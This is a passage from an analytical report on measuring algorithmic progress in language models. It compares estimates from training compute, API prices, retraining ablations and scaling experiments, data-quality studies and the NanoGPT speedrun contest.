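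Despite these disagreements, their forecasts were similar. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored just under 66 in September 2025 after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later the least compute used to train a model scoring 65 would be a twentieth of that, and the critic predicted about a thirteenth. The critic added that this measure overstates catch-up progress in the sense that matters, but agreed that 3x a year underestimates it.

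### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Like the DistilBERT comparison, this method leaves out the teacher's compute. If a student trained with 10²⁴ FLOP matches a teacher trained with 10²⁵, the lowest training compute recorded for that score falls tenfold, although the two runs together took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Synthetic data, which is training text written by a model, has the same effect.

Distillation can make catch-up look especially fast just after a model reaches a new capability level. Once that model is on sale, other developers can collect its answers and may release cheap models trained on them within months.

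Developers can also use one model to train another. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from a version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 that was built on the older model V2.5. The training compute of DeepSeek-V3 alone therefore understates the compute needed to produce it.

Whether to count the teacher model's cost depends on the question. A company trying to match an existing model can ignore that cost because someone has already paid it, but someone forecasting the leading models can't. Scher argues against excluding distilled models from catch-up estimates, since existing models will normally help to train new ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which is sceptical of claims of exponential gains in training efficiency, classes distillation as a data-related improvement and treats it separately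 from the others.

The size of the bias is unknown, because developers often don't disclose whether a model was distilled from another. Ho and colleagues excluded known distilled models from their main estimate but included them in their direct comparison of models, and the results were similar. This is only weak evidence that the bias is small, because both samples still include models whose distillation wasn't disclosed.

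### Estimates from prices

Prices offer a way around the missing compute figures, since companies that sell access to a model usually publish what they charge. They measure the cost of running a model, so any efficiency gain calculated from them is a gain in inference efficiency. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the price per token by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark to get the price of running the whole test, and then fitted

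ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

Here t is time in years, and logit(score) is ln(score/(1 − score)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log price at a fixed score. The main sample contains only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

Prices fell 5.3x a year on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and 11.7x on a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, the estimate was 4.7x, but it rests on so few models that the 90% interval includes rising prices. The paper's overall estimate is a fall of 5x to 10x a year.

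To estimate how much of the price decline came from algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues removed the effects of falling profit margins and falling hardware costs. To remove the first, they looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so competition leaves sellers little room to charge much more than their costs. Prices for this group fell 4.6x a year on the science questions and 4.7x on the mathematics. Hardware costs fell by about 30% a year, and multiplying by 0.7 leaves 3.2x and 3.3x. Tadepalli used the 3.2x figure for inference efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which would give nearly the same result.

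The remainder after these two steps is algorithmic progress only in a broad sense, since it includes distillation, better data and designs that use only some of a model's parameters for each token. It also depends on tracking the lowest price at each capability level. Across all open-weight models, prices for a given science score fell by only 1.2x a year, less than hardware alone would explain, though the uncertainty is large. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers aim for other things, such as speed, rather than a low price on a particular benchmark.

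### Price per token and price per task

Estimates based on the price per token are often much higher. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a fixed level of performance fell by between 9x and 900x a year, depending on the level. For GPT-4's performance on difficult science questions, it fell by 40x a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower estimates partly to counting the tokens used, because a reasoning model can have a lower price per token and still cost more per answer. They also used more models and a later period.

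The number of tokens needed can fall as well. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* compares two OpenAI models that solved roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold. That is equivalent to a fall of about 5x per year, consistent with Epoch AI's very rough estimate of 5x to 10x for the overall trend.

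A price index for the whole market falls much more slowly. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built one from 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale estimated from benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by 0.51 log points a year, or about 1.7x, and other treatments of the data gave 1.4x to 2.4x. The index includes expensive models, but the lowest price among models of above-median capability also fell only 1.6x a year, far less than 40x. Half of the index's fall happened in two months in 2025, when cheap new models entered the market, and the index didn't fall between January and July 2026.

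The price per completed task is the price per token times the number of tokens the task takes, so it may not fall when the price per token does. A model with cheaper tokens may need so many more of them that the task costs the same or more. Zhu tried to measure the price per task but could not establish whether it had fallen, and withdrew an earlier version's claim that it had. The main obstacle was that Zhu had only one measurement of token counts, from mid-2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months.

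Emberson and Roodman at Epoch AI, cited by Zhu, estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen much faster, by about 13x a year since 2023. They tracked the cheapest way to reach each level of performance, across models and settings for how long a model thinks. Zhu has task prices for only 14 of the 87 models on their cost frontier, too few to confirm or refute that figure.

### Whether progress has sped up since 2024

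Reasoning models are the obvious candidate for a recent speed-up. In the August 2025 Epoch AI article that describes DeepSeek's chain of models, Ho and Berg estimated that their effect was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve between pre-training compute and benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much more compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, which was probably built on it. The estimate was about 9x on GPQA Diamond and ranged from 1x to 100x across models and tests. Reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the models' training compute.

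Only part of this gain is in training efficiency. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg compared both versions with its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They attributed about half of the 10x gain to reasoning training and half to longer thinking, or about 3x each, since the two effects multiply. Even without extended thinking, the newer model writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so the 3x from training may partly reflect extra inference compute. The comparison also assumes that the two models differ only in their reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

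A one-off gain raises the measured growth rate only for periods that include it. Scher's lines for 15 and 20 points cover the 28 months from GPT-4 to the middle of 2025. If efficiency grew 3x a year and reasoning added a one-time 10x gain, the average over those months would be about 8x a year, compared with the 11x and 9x that Scher found. Reasoning models could therefore explain much of the gap between his results and the older estimates, without any lasting change in the growth rate.

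The Epoch Capabilities Index gives better evidence of a lasting change, though in capability rather than efficiency. Epoch AI fitted one line to record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 onwards. The line for reasoning models rises by the 14 points a year already mentioned, compared with 6 for the other line. It also starts almost 5 points higher, equivalent to about nine months of progress at the old pace. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, estimated that the rate rose from about 8 to 15 points a year in April 2024, several months before the first reasoning model came out. The data therefore don't fix the date of the change or the old rate very precisely.

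Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several kinds of curve on four measures of AI capability by checking how well each curve predicted later models' results. It found that progress had sped up on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The fourth, a coding test called WeirdML that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The first three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models on such tasks. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

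Converting the ECI trend into a rate of algorithmic progress gives an implausibly high rate. Suppose that before September 2024 training compute grew 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, so that effective compute grew 15x a year and produced the rise of 6 points a year. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, a rise of 14 points a year would require effective compute to grow about 550x a year. If training compute still grew 5x a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow about 110x, well above even Scher's weighted average.

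More likely, inference compute, which this calculation leaves out, contributed a large part of the rise. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the leading models became 3x to 18x more expensive each year. They also found that scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast when the price of running the test was held fixed.

The spacing of the capability scale is another problem. When Zhu removed six suspect benchmarks from a similar scale, the ranking of models hardly changed, but in one version of the analysis the estimated yearly fall in prices shrank from 0.89 to 0.38 log points. Comparing 6 with 14 points a year assumes that a point represents the same difference in capability at both ends of the scale, and agreement on how models rank can't establish that.

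Scher's data measure compute directly and show little sign of a speed-up within his period. When he used only models released since July 2024, the median rate rose from 16x to just 17x a year. The compute needed seems to fall faster at higher capability levels. Gundlach and colleagues found the same for prices, which fell 31x a year in their highest band of science scores and 1.7x in the lowest. But models reached the higher levels more recently, so this could mean either that progress has sped up or that compute and prices fall fastest in the first year after a model reaches a new level.

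## Experiments that retrain models with old and new methods

All the estimates so far come from models that companies built for their own purposes. A more direct approach is to train one model with a method from 2017 and another with its modern replacement, using the same text, and measure how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. Because the researcher sets the compute, the selection bias that Whitfill described cannot arise. However, academics can only afford to do this with very small models, so they have to extrapolate to large ones.

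The main study of this kind is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by an MIT team under Hans Gundlach, who also led the study of prices described above. It came out in November 2025, and a later version went to the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The results changed between versions, and the figures below are from the latest one unless otherwise noted.

### Removing one method at a time

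An ablation removes one part of a system to find out how much that part contributes. The MIT team took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component with an older or alternative version, and retrained the model. They then compared how much compute the two versions needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Reaching that loss took roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP, about a hundred-billionth of the compute used in the largest training runs.

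| Component | Change | Saving in compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position of normalization (rescaling the signals inside the network) | before each layer instead of after it | 1.87x |
| Optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters) | AdamW instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67x |
| Position encoding (how the model represents word order) | rotary instead of sinusoidal | 1.44x |
| Activation function | SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17x |
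| Type of normalization | RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | 1.09x |
| Learning-rate schedule | any of three common schedules | under 1.05x |

These savings do not multiply. When the team reverted four components at once, to get something like the original 2017 transformer, the individual results predicted a 3.55x loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was 1.33x. The team thinks this is because components suit each other. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping one part at a time makes each part look more important than it was.

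Together, all the tested changes improved efficiency 7.9x over the kind of network used before the transformer, though multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7x. The team then multiplied the 7.9x by rough estimates from other studies for three things it had not tested: 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 3x for better data, and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The result is 76x, about 290 times smaller than the 2024 study's 22,000x.

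### Repeating the comparison at several sizes

An ablation at one size can't show whether the saving would be the same in a larger model. In a scaling experiment, researchers repeat the comparison at several sizes and plot loss against compute on logarithmic axes. If the better method's line is steeper, its saving grows with the size of the run, and the method is a scale-dependent improvement.

The MIT team compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which were the standard design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps what it remembers in a summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at each earlier token directly. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. The team subtracted 1.9 from every loss, as an estimate of the part that no model could remove, and fitted

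L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

where C is training compute and A is a constant. The exponent α, which determines how fast the loss falls, was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, which takes a transformer about 10¹⁵ FLOP. It needed 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4, which takes a transformer about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. (The first version of the paper gave 6.3x and 26x.) Extending the curves to the training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77, close to the 60x that Ho and colleagues attributed to the transformer in their 2024 study.

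The other changes hardly altered the slope. The 2017-style transformer had an exponent of 0.089, and switching the optimizer made little difference, so the team treated the savings from these changes as the same at every scale. The gap between 0.089 and the modern transformer's 0.093 would roughly double the saving from the modern components between 10¹⁵ and 10²² FLOP, but that is small compared with the growth in the transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

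### The Chinchilla rebalancing

The second scale-dependent improvement is a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute (C) into a bigger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27. In 2022 the DeepMind study behind the Chinchilla law found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate.

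The recommendations differ greatly for large runs. With 10²³ FLOP, Kaplan's formula gives a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla law gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. Researchers later traced Kaplan's error to the small models in his experiments, a parameter count that left out part of the network, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

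The MIT team calculated the saving from the two formulas rather than by experiment. Its equation gives a saving of about 1.2x at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7x at 1.3 × 10²² and 7x at 10²³. This assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022 and the Chinchilla law afterwards, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the mistake in Kaplan's rule went uncorrected for two years because it wasted little compute until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

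### What the gains add up to

The team extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the amount of compute it uses for 2023. At that level, moving from an LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla rebalancing cuts it by another 3.7x. All other changes contribute 2.6x, mostly through mixture-of-experts designs. The total is about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year since 2012. The first two changes, which are scale-dependent, make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

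The 1.3 × 10²² FLOP figure comes from a trend across all notable models, whose training compute grew about 4.1x a year. It is far below the compute of the largest runs of 2023, so "frontier" in descriptions of this paper does not mean the models trained with the most compute at the time.

Other descriptions of the paper give different totals, partly because they use earlier versions and partly because they count from different years.

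| Source | Total gain | Compute level | Implied yearly rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latest version, small scale | 76x | 10¹⁵ FLOP | 1.5x (2012 to 2023) |
| Latest version, extrapolated | 3,360x | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 2.1x (2012 to 2023) |
| ICML abstract | 6,930x | 2023 level | 2.2x (2012 to 2023) |
| First version, extrapolated | 21,400x | 2025 level, close to 10²³ FLOP | 3.5x (2017 to 2025) |

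The total in the ICML abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* matches the 2.23x a year in Epoch AI's post. The last row is from James Tillman's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Tillman's rate is higher mostly because he spreads the gain over eight years. Over the thirteen years since 2012, the same gain would give 2.2x a year. Cunningham and colleagues put the ICML paper's result at 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at the frontier. The small-scale figure still holds, but the paper's latest version supports only 2.1x at the frontier.

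### Rising efficiency without new inventions

Two loss curves with different slopes are enough to produce steady "progress" with no further inventions. Suppose an LSTM trained with compute C_L reaches the same loss as a transformer trained with C_T. Setting the two fitted curves equal gives

C_L / C_T ∝ C_T^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = C_T^0.39

so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. Now suppose that nobody improves on the transformer after 2017, but training compute keeps growing 4.1x a year. The advantage then grows by a factor of 4.1^0.39, or about 1.7x a year. Anyone who measures efficiency against the LSTM will report rapid algorithmic progress, even though every model uses the same method.

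If compute stopped growing, the advantage would stay constant and this part of the growth rate would immediately fall to zero. The historical rate therefore includes both gains from new methods, which could keep coming under a fixed compute budget, and returns on old methods that grow only when compute does.

The measured rate also depends on which old method is the reference. In one of the paper's examples, the efficiency of a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs. Relative to ordinary transformers, the same models have a constant 2x advantage, so the growth rate is zero. Both rates are correct, but only the second applies to developers who already use transformers.

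In a note for Forethought, Tillman roughly estimates how much of the past rate depended on compute. Using the first version of the paper, Tillman finds that the gain would have been 155x instead of 21,400x if every training run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the doubling time would have lengthened from about 7 months to 13. Even 155x overstates the steady flow of new methods, because most of it comes from the one-time switch to the transformer. The improvements that the MIT team treats as independent of scale total 2.6x, or about 1.17x a year from 2017 to 2023, not counting better data.

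### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The transformer experiments used up to roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, judging by the largest model and the amount of text per parameter. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² therefore covers nearly five orders of magnitude. In his post for Epoch AI, Ho objects to the length of the extrapolation in the first version, which went even further. He adds that scale-dependence could change with scale, so two lines that diverge among tiny models may not keep diverging at the same rate among large ones.

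The evidence is thinner for LSTMs than for transformers. An LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4 on the fitted curve, but the largest LSTM in the study probably took only about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. So even the 29x figure seems to rely on extending the LSTM curve past the data.

Small errors in the slopes make a large difference over such distances. When the team changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x, or 1.8x to 2.6x a year over eleven years. Another version of the test gave a range of 17x to 2.16 million x, but it is less informative because it also changed the predicted losses in the range where the team had measurements. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the paper's claim about where the gains came from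 is much more reliable than its estimate of the total gain.

Tuning could affect the slopes. Many researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but the team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. The team tuned the learning rate separately for each design and checked that one LSTM layer worked better than two. It still could not rule out that better settings would make the LSTM scale almost as well as the transformer, which would reduce the transformer's share of the gains.

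Other omissions could have the opposite effect. Forethought's note cites two studies of mixture-of-experts designs, one estimating a gain of 7x at 10²² FLOP and the other 20x at 10²⁰. In both, the gain keeps growing with compute, while the MIT team assumed a constant 2x. If either study is right, the MIT team's total is too low, and an even larger share of the true total depends on scale.

The team didn't test post-training or anything from after 2023. Tillman expects reasoning training to depend on scale too, because a model has to solve some problems before a developer can reward it for doing so, and small models solve too few. He says some of his conclusions depend on this effect, but he knows of no experiment that measures it. The MIT results are good evidence that the largest improvements in pre-training before 2023 depended on scale, but they don't establish the same for progress since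 then.

### Whether researchers would have found other methods

Cunningham and colleagues think the MIT paper shows "conclusively" that the usual model of algorithmic progress is wrong. In an appendix, they write that model as C = A · T, where C is now capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Doubling A always doubles C. They contrast it with a deliberately extreme alternative:

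C = min(A, T) · T

Here, better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more. If T then doubles to 200, capability rises fourfold to 40,000, because the larger run can use more of the algorithmic improvement. In this case, automated researchers could make excellent discoveries, but AI would hardly improve until someone built more data centres.

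The appendix then gives a reason not to draw that conclusion from the past. Developers expected their compute to keep growing, so they looked for methods that would help in larger runs. With a fixed compute budget, they would have had no reason to look for such methods and no way to test them. They might have found better ways to use small runs instead, as academic groups already do to some extent. Economists call it directed technical change when research follows incentives. The bias towards large scale would then reflect what researchers were looking for rather than what they could have found.

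The argument is plausible, but the appendix does not measure how much such research could improve efficiency. Academic groups have worked with small budgets throughout this period, and the MIT ablations found only modest gains at the scales those groups can afford. This counts somewhat against the argument, though many academics were looking for methods that would work in larger models. Public contests to train a small model as fast as possible are a better test, because all entrants are trying to save compute at a fixed scale.

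Tillman thinks scale-dependence could make progress under fixed compute either slower or faster than older forecasts assumed. It could be slower because the past rate at fixed compute was lower than people thought. It could be faster because each new level of compute may make new methods worth using, and researchers have had little time to explore the ones at today's level. If compute stopped growing at a much higher level than today's, there might be many improvements left to find. The possibility of faster progress is harder to test, since it concerns methods that nobody has found yet.

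### How much of the gain is better data

The MIT team trained all its models on the same collection of web text, so its experiments don't measure the effect of better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that better data explains much of what people call algorithmic progress. He names only a few algorithmic changes that have had a real effect in recent years. The largest are reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and "mid-training", an extra stage between pre-training and post-training. He says both depend heavily on their datasets. Smaller ones include finer-grained mixture-of-experts designs and perhaps a new optimizer called Muon. He considers most of these changes tiny compared with the effect of better data.

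Millidge's claim rests largely on his experience in the field. Ho finds some support for it in developers' spending. Epoch AI's post reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. This spending shows that developers value data highly, but it does not show how much compute the data saves.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the claim by retraining models. They chose one openly published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, a fully open model. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered by a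 program that predicts which text will help a model. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed by 12x (about 1.5x a year), and six years of better model recipes cut it by 3.7x (about 1.24x a year). Changing both together cut it by about 15x over the six years, or 1.57x a year.

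Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent, because adding a model effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. The compute savings fit this conclusion less well, since independent gains of 12x and 3.7x would combine to 44x, about three times the measured 15x. The MIT ablations overstated the combined gain by a similar factor, so combining separately measured improvements seems to exaggerate progress in data as well as in algorithms.

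The result supports Millidge for small models, but it may not hold for large ones. A small model can absorb only a limited amount, so the choice of text matters a great deal. A large model needs far more text, and strict filtering may leave so little that the developer has to repeat it many times. Patel and Han raise this problem, and Forethought's note cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText in the experiment. Patel and Han expect it to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs because it contains much more text.

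Evidence from somewhat larger runs suggests a smaller effect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a comparison of web datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. The researchers who ran the comparison claimed a tenfold compute saving for their own new dataset, but most of the older datasets were within a factor of three of one another.

The experiment also understates what better model recipes contributed. Many of them made large training runs possible by keeping training stable or reducing memory use, which doesn't appear as a compute saving at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Patel and Han also left out data written by experts or by other models, and developers now spend heavily on both kinds.

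### Sorting the gains by type

Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which he revised in February 2026, divides the gains into five types.

| Type of gain | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core learning algorithm | network design, optimizer | the transformer, then probably under 10x since 2018 |
| Longer inputs | methods that reduce the memory needed for long texts | important, but no figure |
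| Optimization for particular hardware | faster code, lower-precision arithmetic | can be large, but has a ceiling |
| Data | expert-written text, distillation, filtering | important, but no general figure |
| New abilities and uses | reasoning training, images, use of tools | not measurable as efficiency |

Byrnes's estimate of under 10x, or about 30% a year, combines roughly 3x for mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5x for five smaller changes, and a guess of 2x for everything the MIT paper left out. He gave 3x to 5x in an earlier version of the post, but raised the figure after readers pointed out omissions. He says he is not an expert and has never trained a language model. Because many of his figures come from the MIT paper, his agreement with it is not independent evidence.

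Byrnes's distinction between core algorithms and hardware-specific optimization is useful whatever the exact numbers are. Hardware-specific optimization has a limit, since a chip can't do more than 100% of the work it was built for. Its gains are also easy to count twice. If a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity and then buys many more chips, it may find that the larger network runs at only 40%. Engineers who get it back to 60% have made training 1.5x faster, but only as fast as it would have been if the new chips had worked as well as the old ones. Someone who counts the new chips at 60% and adds a 1.5x algorithmic gain has counted the same improvement twice. Byrnes suspects that the estimate of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, includes some of this double counting.

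Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall in cost could come from 6x cheaper hardware, 2.5x from optimization, 5x from better learning algorithms and 8x from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, and together they give a 40x reduction over seven years, or 1.7x a year. This is close to Patel and Han's 1.57x and to the 1.5x that the MIT team's small-scale total implies. But Byrnes chose his factors to be consistent with the total, so the check shows only that his account is possible.

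Millidge and Byrnes agree that core algorithms have improved slowly since the transformer and that data matters a great deal. Byrnes adds that better data probably improves benchmark scores and practical performance more than it improves perplexity, which helps to reconcile this view with the MIT results. The 2024 study measured perplexity, so careful selection of educational web pages can't explain much of its 22,000x estimate, but scale-dependent methods can. Later estimates used benchmark scores or time horizons, where better data should have a much larger effect.

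If compute stopped growing, the advantage of scale-dependent methods would immediately stop growing too, but developers could keep improving their data without larger training runs. Gains from filtering will eventually run out, since most of the datasets in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from the same web archive. But developers can keep paying experts for new material and building new practice problems for reinforcement learning, so progress from those sources depends more on how much they are willing to spend.

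## A public contest to train a small model faster

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The AI researcher Keller Jordan started it in 2024. All contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and the same training text, a collection of web pages called FineWeb. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on pages it has not seen, which is about what Andrej Karpathy's 2024 copy of the smallest GPT-2 achieved. Contestants can change almost everything else, including the network design, the optimizer and the code.

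According to an April 2026 note by METR, 36 contributors had set 77 records by March 2026 and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. The code for every record is public. Because machines differ slightly in speed, a contestant first reruns the previous record on their own machine, and only the improvement over that rerun counts.

This history avoids most of the problems with the earlier estimates. Nobody has to guess how much compute a company used, and contestants can't make up for a weak method by using more compute. But the contest covers only one small scale. A run takes on the order of 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a hundred-millionth of the compute in the largest training runs. The contest also leaves out gains from better data and post-training, and it records only the ideas that worked.

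### How fast the record has fallen

A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5x a year, but much of it was catching up. The starting recipe was close to GPT-2's, so the first contestants could apply several years of published improvements within months. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, therefore treats the contest's gains as progress since 2019. Spread over seven years, the saving in operations is about 1.6x a year. Including his very rough estimate of a tenfold gain from better data and better choices about how much of it to use raises the rate to about 2.2x.

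His team's retraining experiments imply almost the same rate for models of this size, 1.58x a year from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach calls the match suspiciously close, and it is partly a coincidence, because the experiments include the switch from LSTMs to transformers, whereas every contestant starts with a transformer. For 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover, the experiments give a total gain of 2.85x and the contest's average rate gives 6.8x. Gundlach suspects that some contest tricks would not work in larger models and that his team missed some real improvements.

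By January 2025, contestants had mostly caught up with published research, so counting only from then avoids the choice of a starting year. Training time fell by 57% over the next 15 months, a speedup of about 2x a year. This gives some support to Cunningham and colleagues' argument that researchers can find improvements at a fixed scale if they look for them, though some of the contest's improvements may help only this particular model.

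### Saving operations and saving time

The contest measures training time, which a developer can also reduce without reducing the number of operations, for example by keeping the chips busier. Gundlach had AI tools estimate the number of operations in each record-setting run and found that it fell almost as fast as the training time. Everything other than the reduction in operations made training only about 1.1x faster over the whole contest.

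That figure may be too low. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists rough savings from 16 changes made in 2025, and engineering changes account for about 9 of the 28 seconds saved. A third of a 20% drop is a speed-up of around 1.07x, so three months of engineering would equal most of Gundlach's total for two years.

The contest's starting code was already fast, so earlier gains of this kind may have been larger. In 2024 Karpathy spent $672 to match the largest GPT-2, which had cost $43,000 to $50,000. Gundlach attributes a factor of ten in this cost reduction to cheaper hardware and a factor of three to fewer operations, which leaves a bit more than 2x unexplained. His inputs could be wrong by a factor of four, so the true remainder could be negligible or quite large.

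Whitfill's estimate is much higher. METR reports that he puts the total speed-up since 2019 at 707x on fixed hardware, which matches the 700-fold fall in GPT-2's training time given at the start. He estimates that the number of operations needed fell by only 1.6x to 1.7x a year, or about 27x to 41x over the seven years. The remaining factor of 17 to 26 comes from running more operations per second on the same chips, so the 700-fold figure greatly overstates algorithmic progress.

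### Where the improvements came from

With help from an AI model, METR sorted the records by where the idea came from and how hard it would be to think of. Ideas that contestants imported directly from a paper or software library gave a 6.7x speed-up. Ideas they adapted substantially gave 3.0x, and ideas they invented in the contest gave 1.6x. These factors multiply, so on a logarithmic scale imported ideas account for a little over half of the total speed-up and invented ones for about a seventh. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

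Shallow changes, such as tuning a setting or upgrading a library, and moderate ones, such as adapting a known technique, together gave a speedup of about 21x, leaving only 1.5x for deeper ideas. Gundlach sorted the records by type of change and found that architecture contributed most. These were changes within a transformer, such as new activation functions, rather than a move to a different kind of network.

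METR's note and Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, give examples:

| Change | Origin | Fall in training time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A bundle of known techniques, including a new activation function | imported | 32% |
| FlexAttention, a library for faster attention | imported | 30% |
| Muon optimizer | invented | 21% |
| Shortcuts between layers, from computer vision | adapted | 8% |
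| Newer version of PyTorch, the underlying software | imported | 8% |
| Paired head attention, a new form of attention | invented | 3% |

Muon is the contest's best-known invention. It treats the update to each layer's parameters as a matrix and evens out its strength in different directions, so that a few directions don't dominate. In October 2024 it cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Developers then used it to train far larger models, including Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, and GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion. Ideas from a tiny model can therefore be useful in a very large one, though adoption alone does not show how much compute Muon saves there.

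A second, medium track uses a 350-million-parameter model and a target loss of 2.92. Gundlach found similar gains on both tracks, slightly larger for the small model. The comparison is not a very strong test, because most of the medium track's gain came from transferring small-track methods in a single step. None of the contest's methods clearly saves more as models grow, which fits the contest's rate being lower than the 2024 study's. Some, such as a finely tuned learning rate, work only at one size, and Jordan has said that some are unlikely to scale.

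### The cost of a 1% speed-up

In July 2026 METR published an estimate of how much human labour these improvements took. It interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the 82 records up to April 2026. For six of those records, they reported 142 hours of work and a combined speed-up of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from its code and discussion, then raised the results by 58% because they were lower than the contributors' figures. METR estimates that each 1% speed-up since January 2025 has taken around 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

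If that cost stayed constant, halving the training time would take about 1,100 hours of work, or roughly $170,000. The same method gives an estimate of about 1,650 hours for the whole contest, less than one person's full-time work for a year. Before January 2025, a 1% speed-up cost only about $200, because outside researchers had already done most of the work.

These figures are very uncertain. Among the six records, the time per 1% ranged from about 4 to 53 hours. The estimate leaves out about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion that one contributor reported over the year, as well as time spent by people who tried but never set a record.

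More surprisingly, a 1% speed-up cost about the same when the record was three minutes as when it was one and a half. In a standard economic model of research,

growth rate of A = R · A^(−β)

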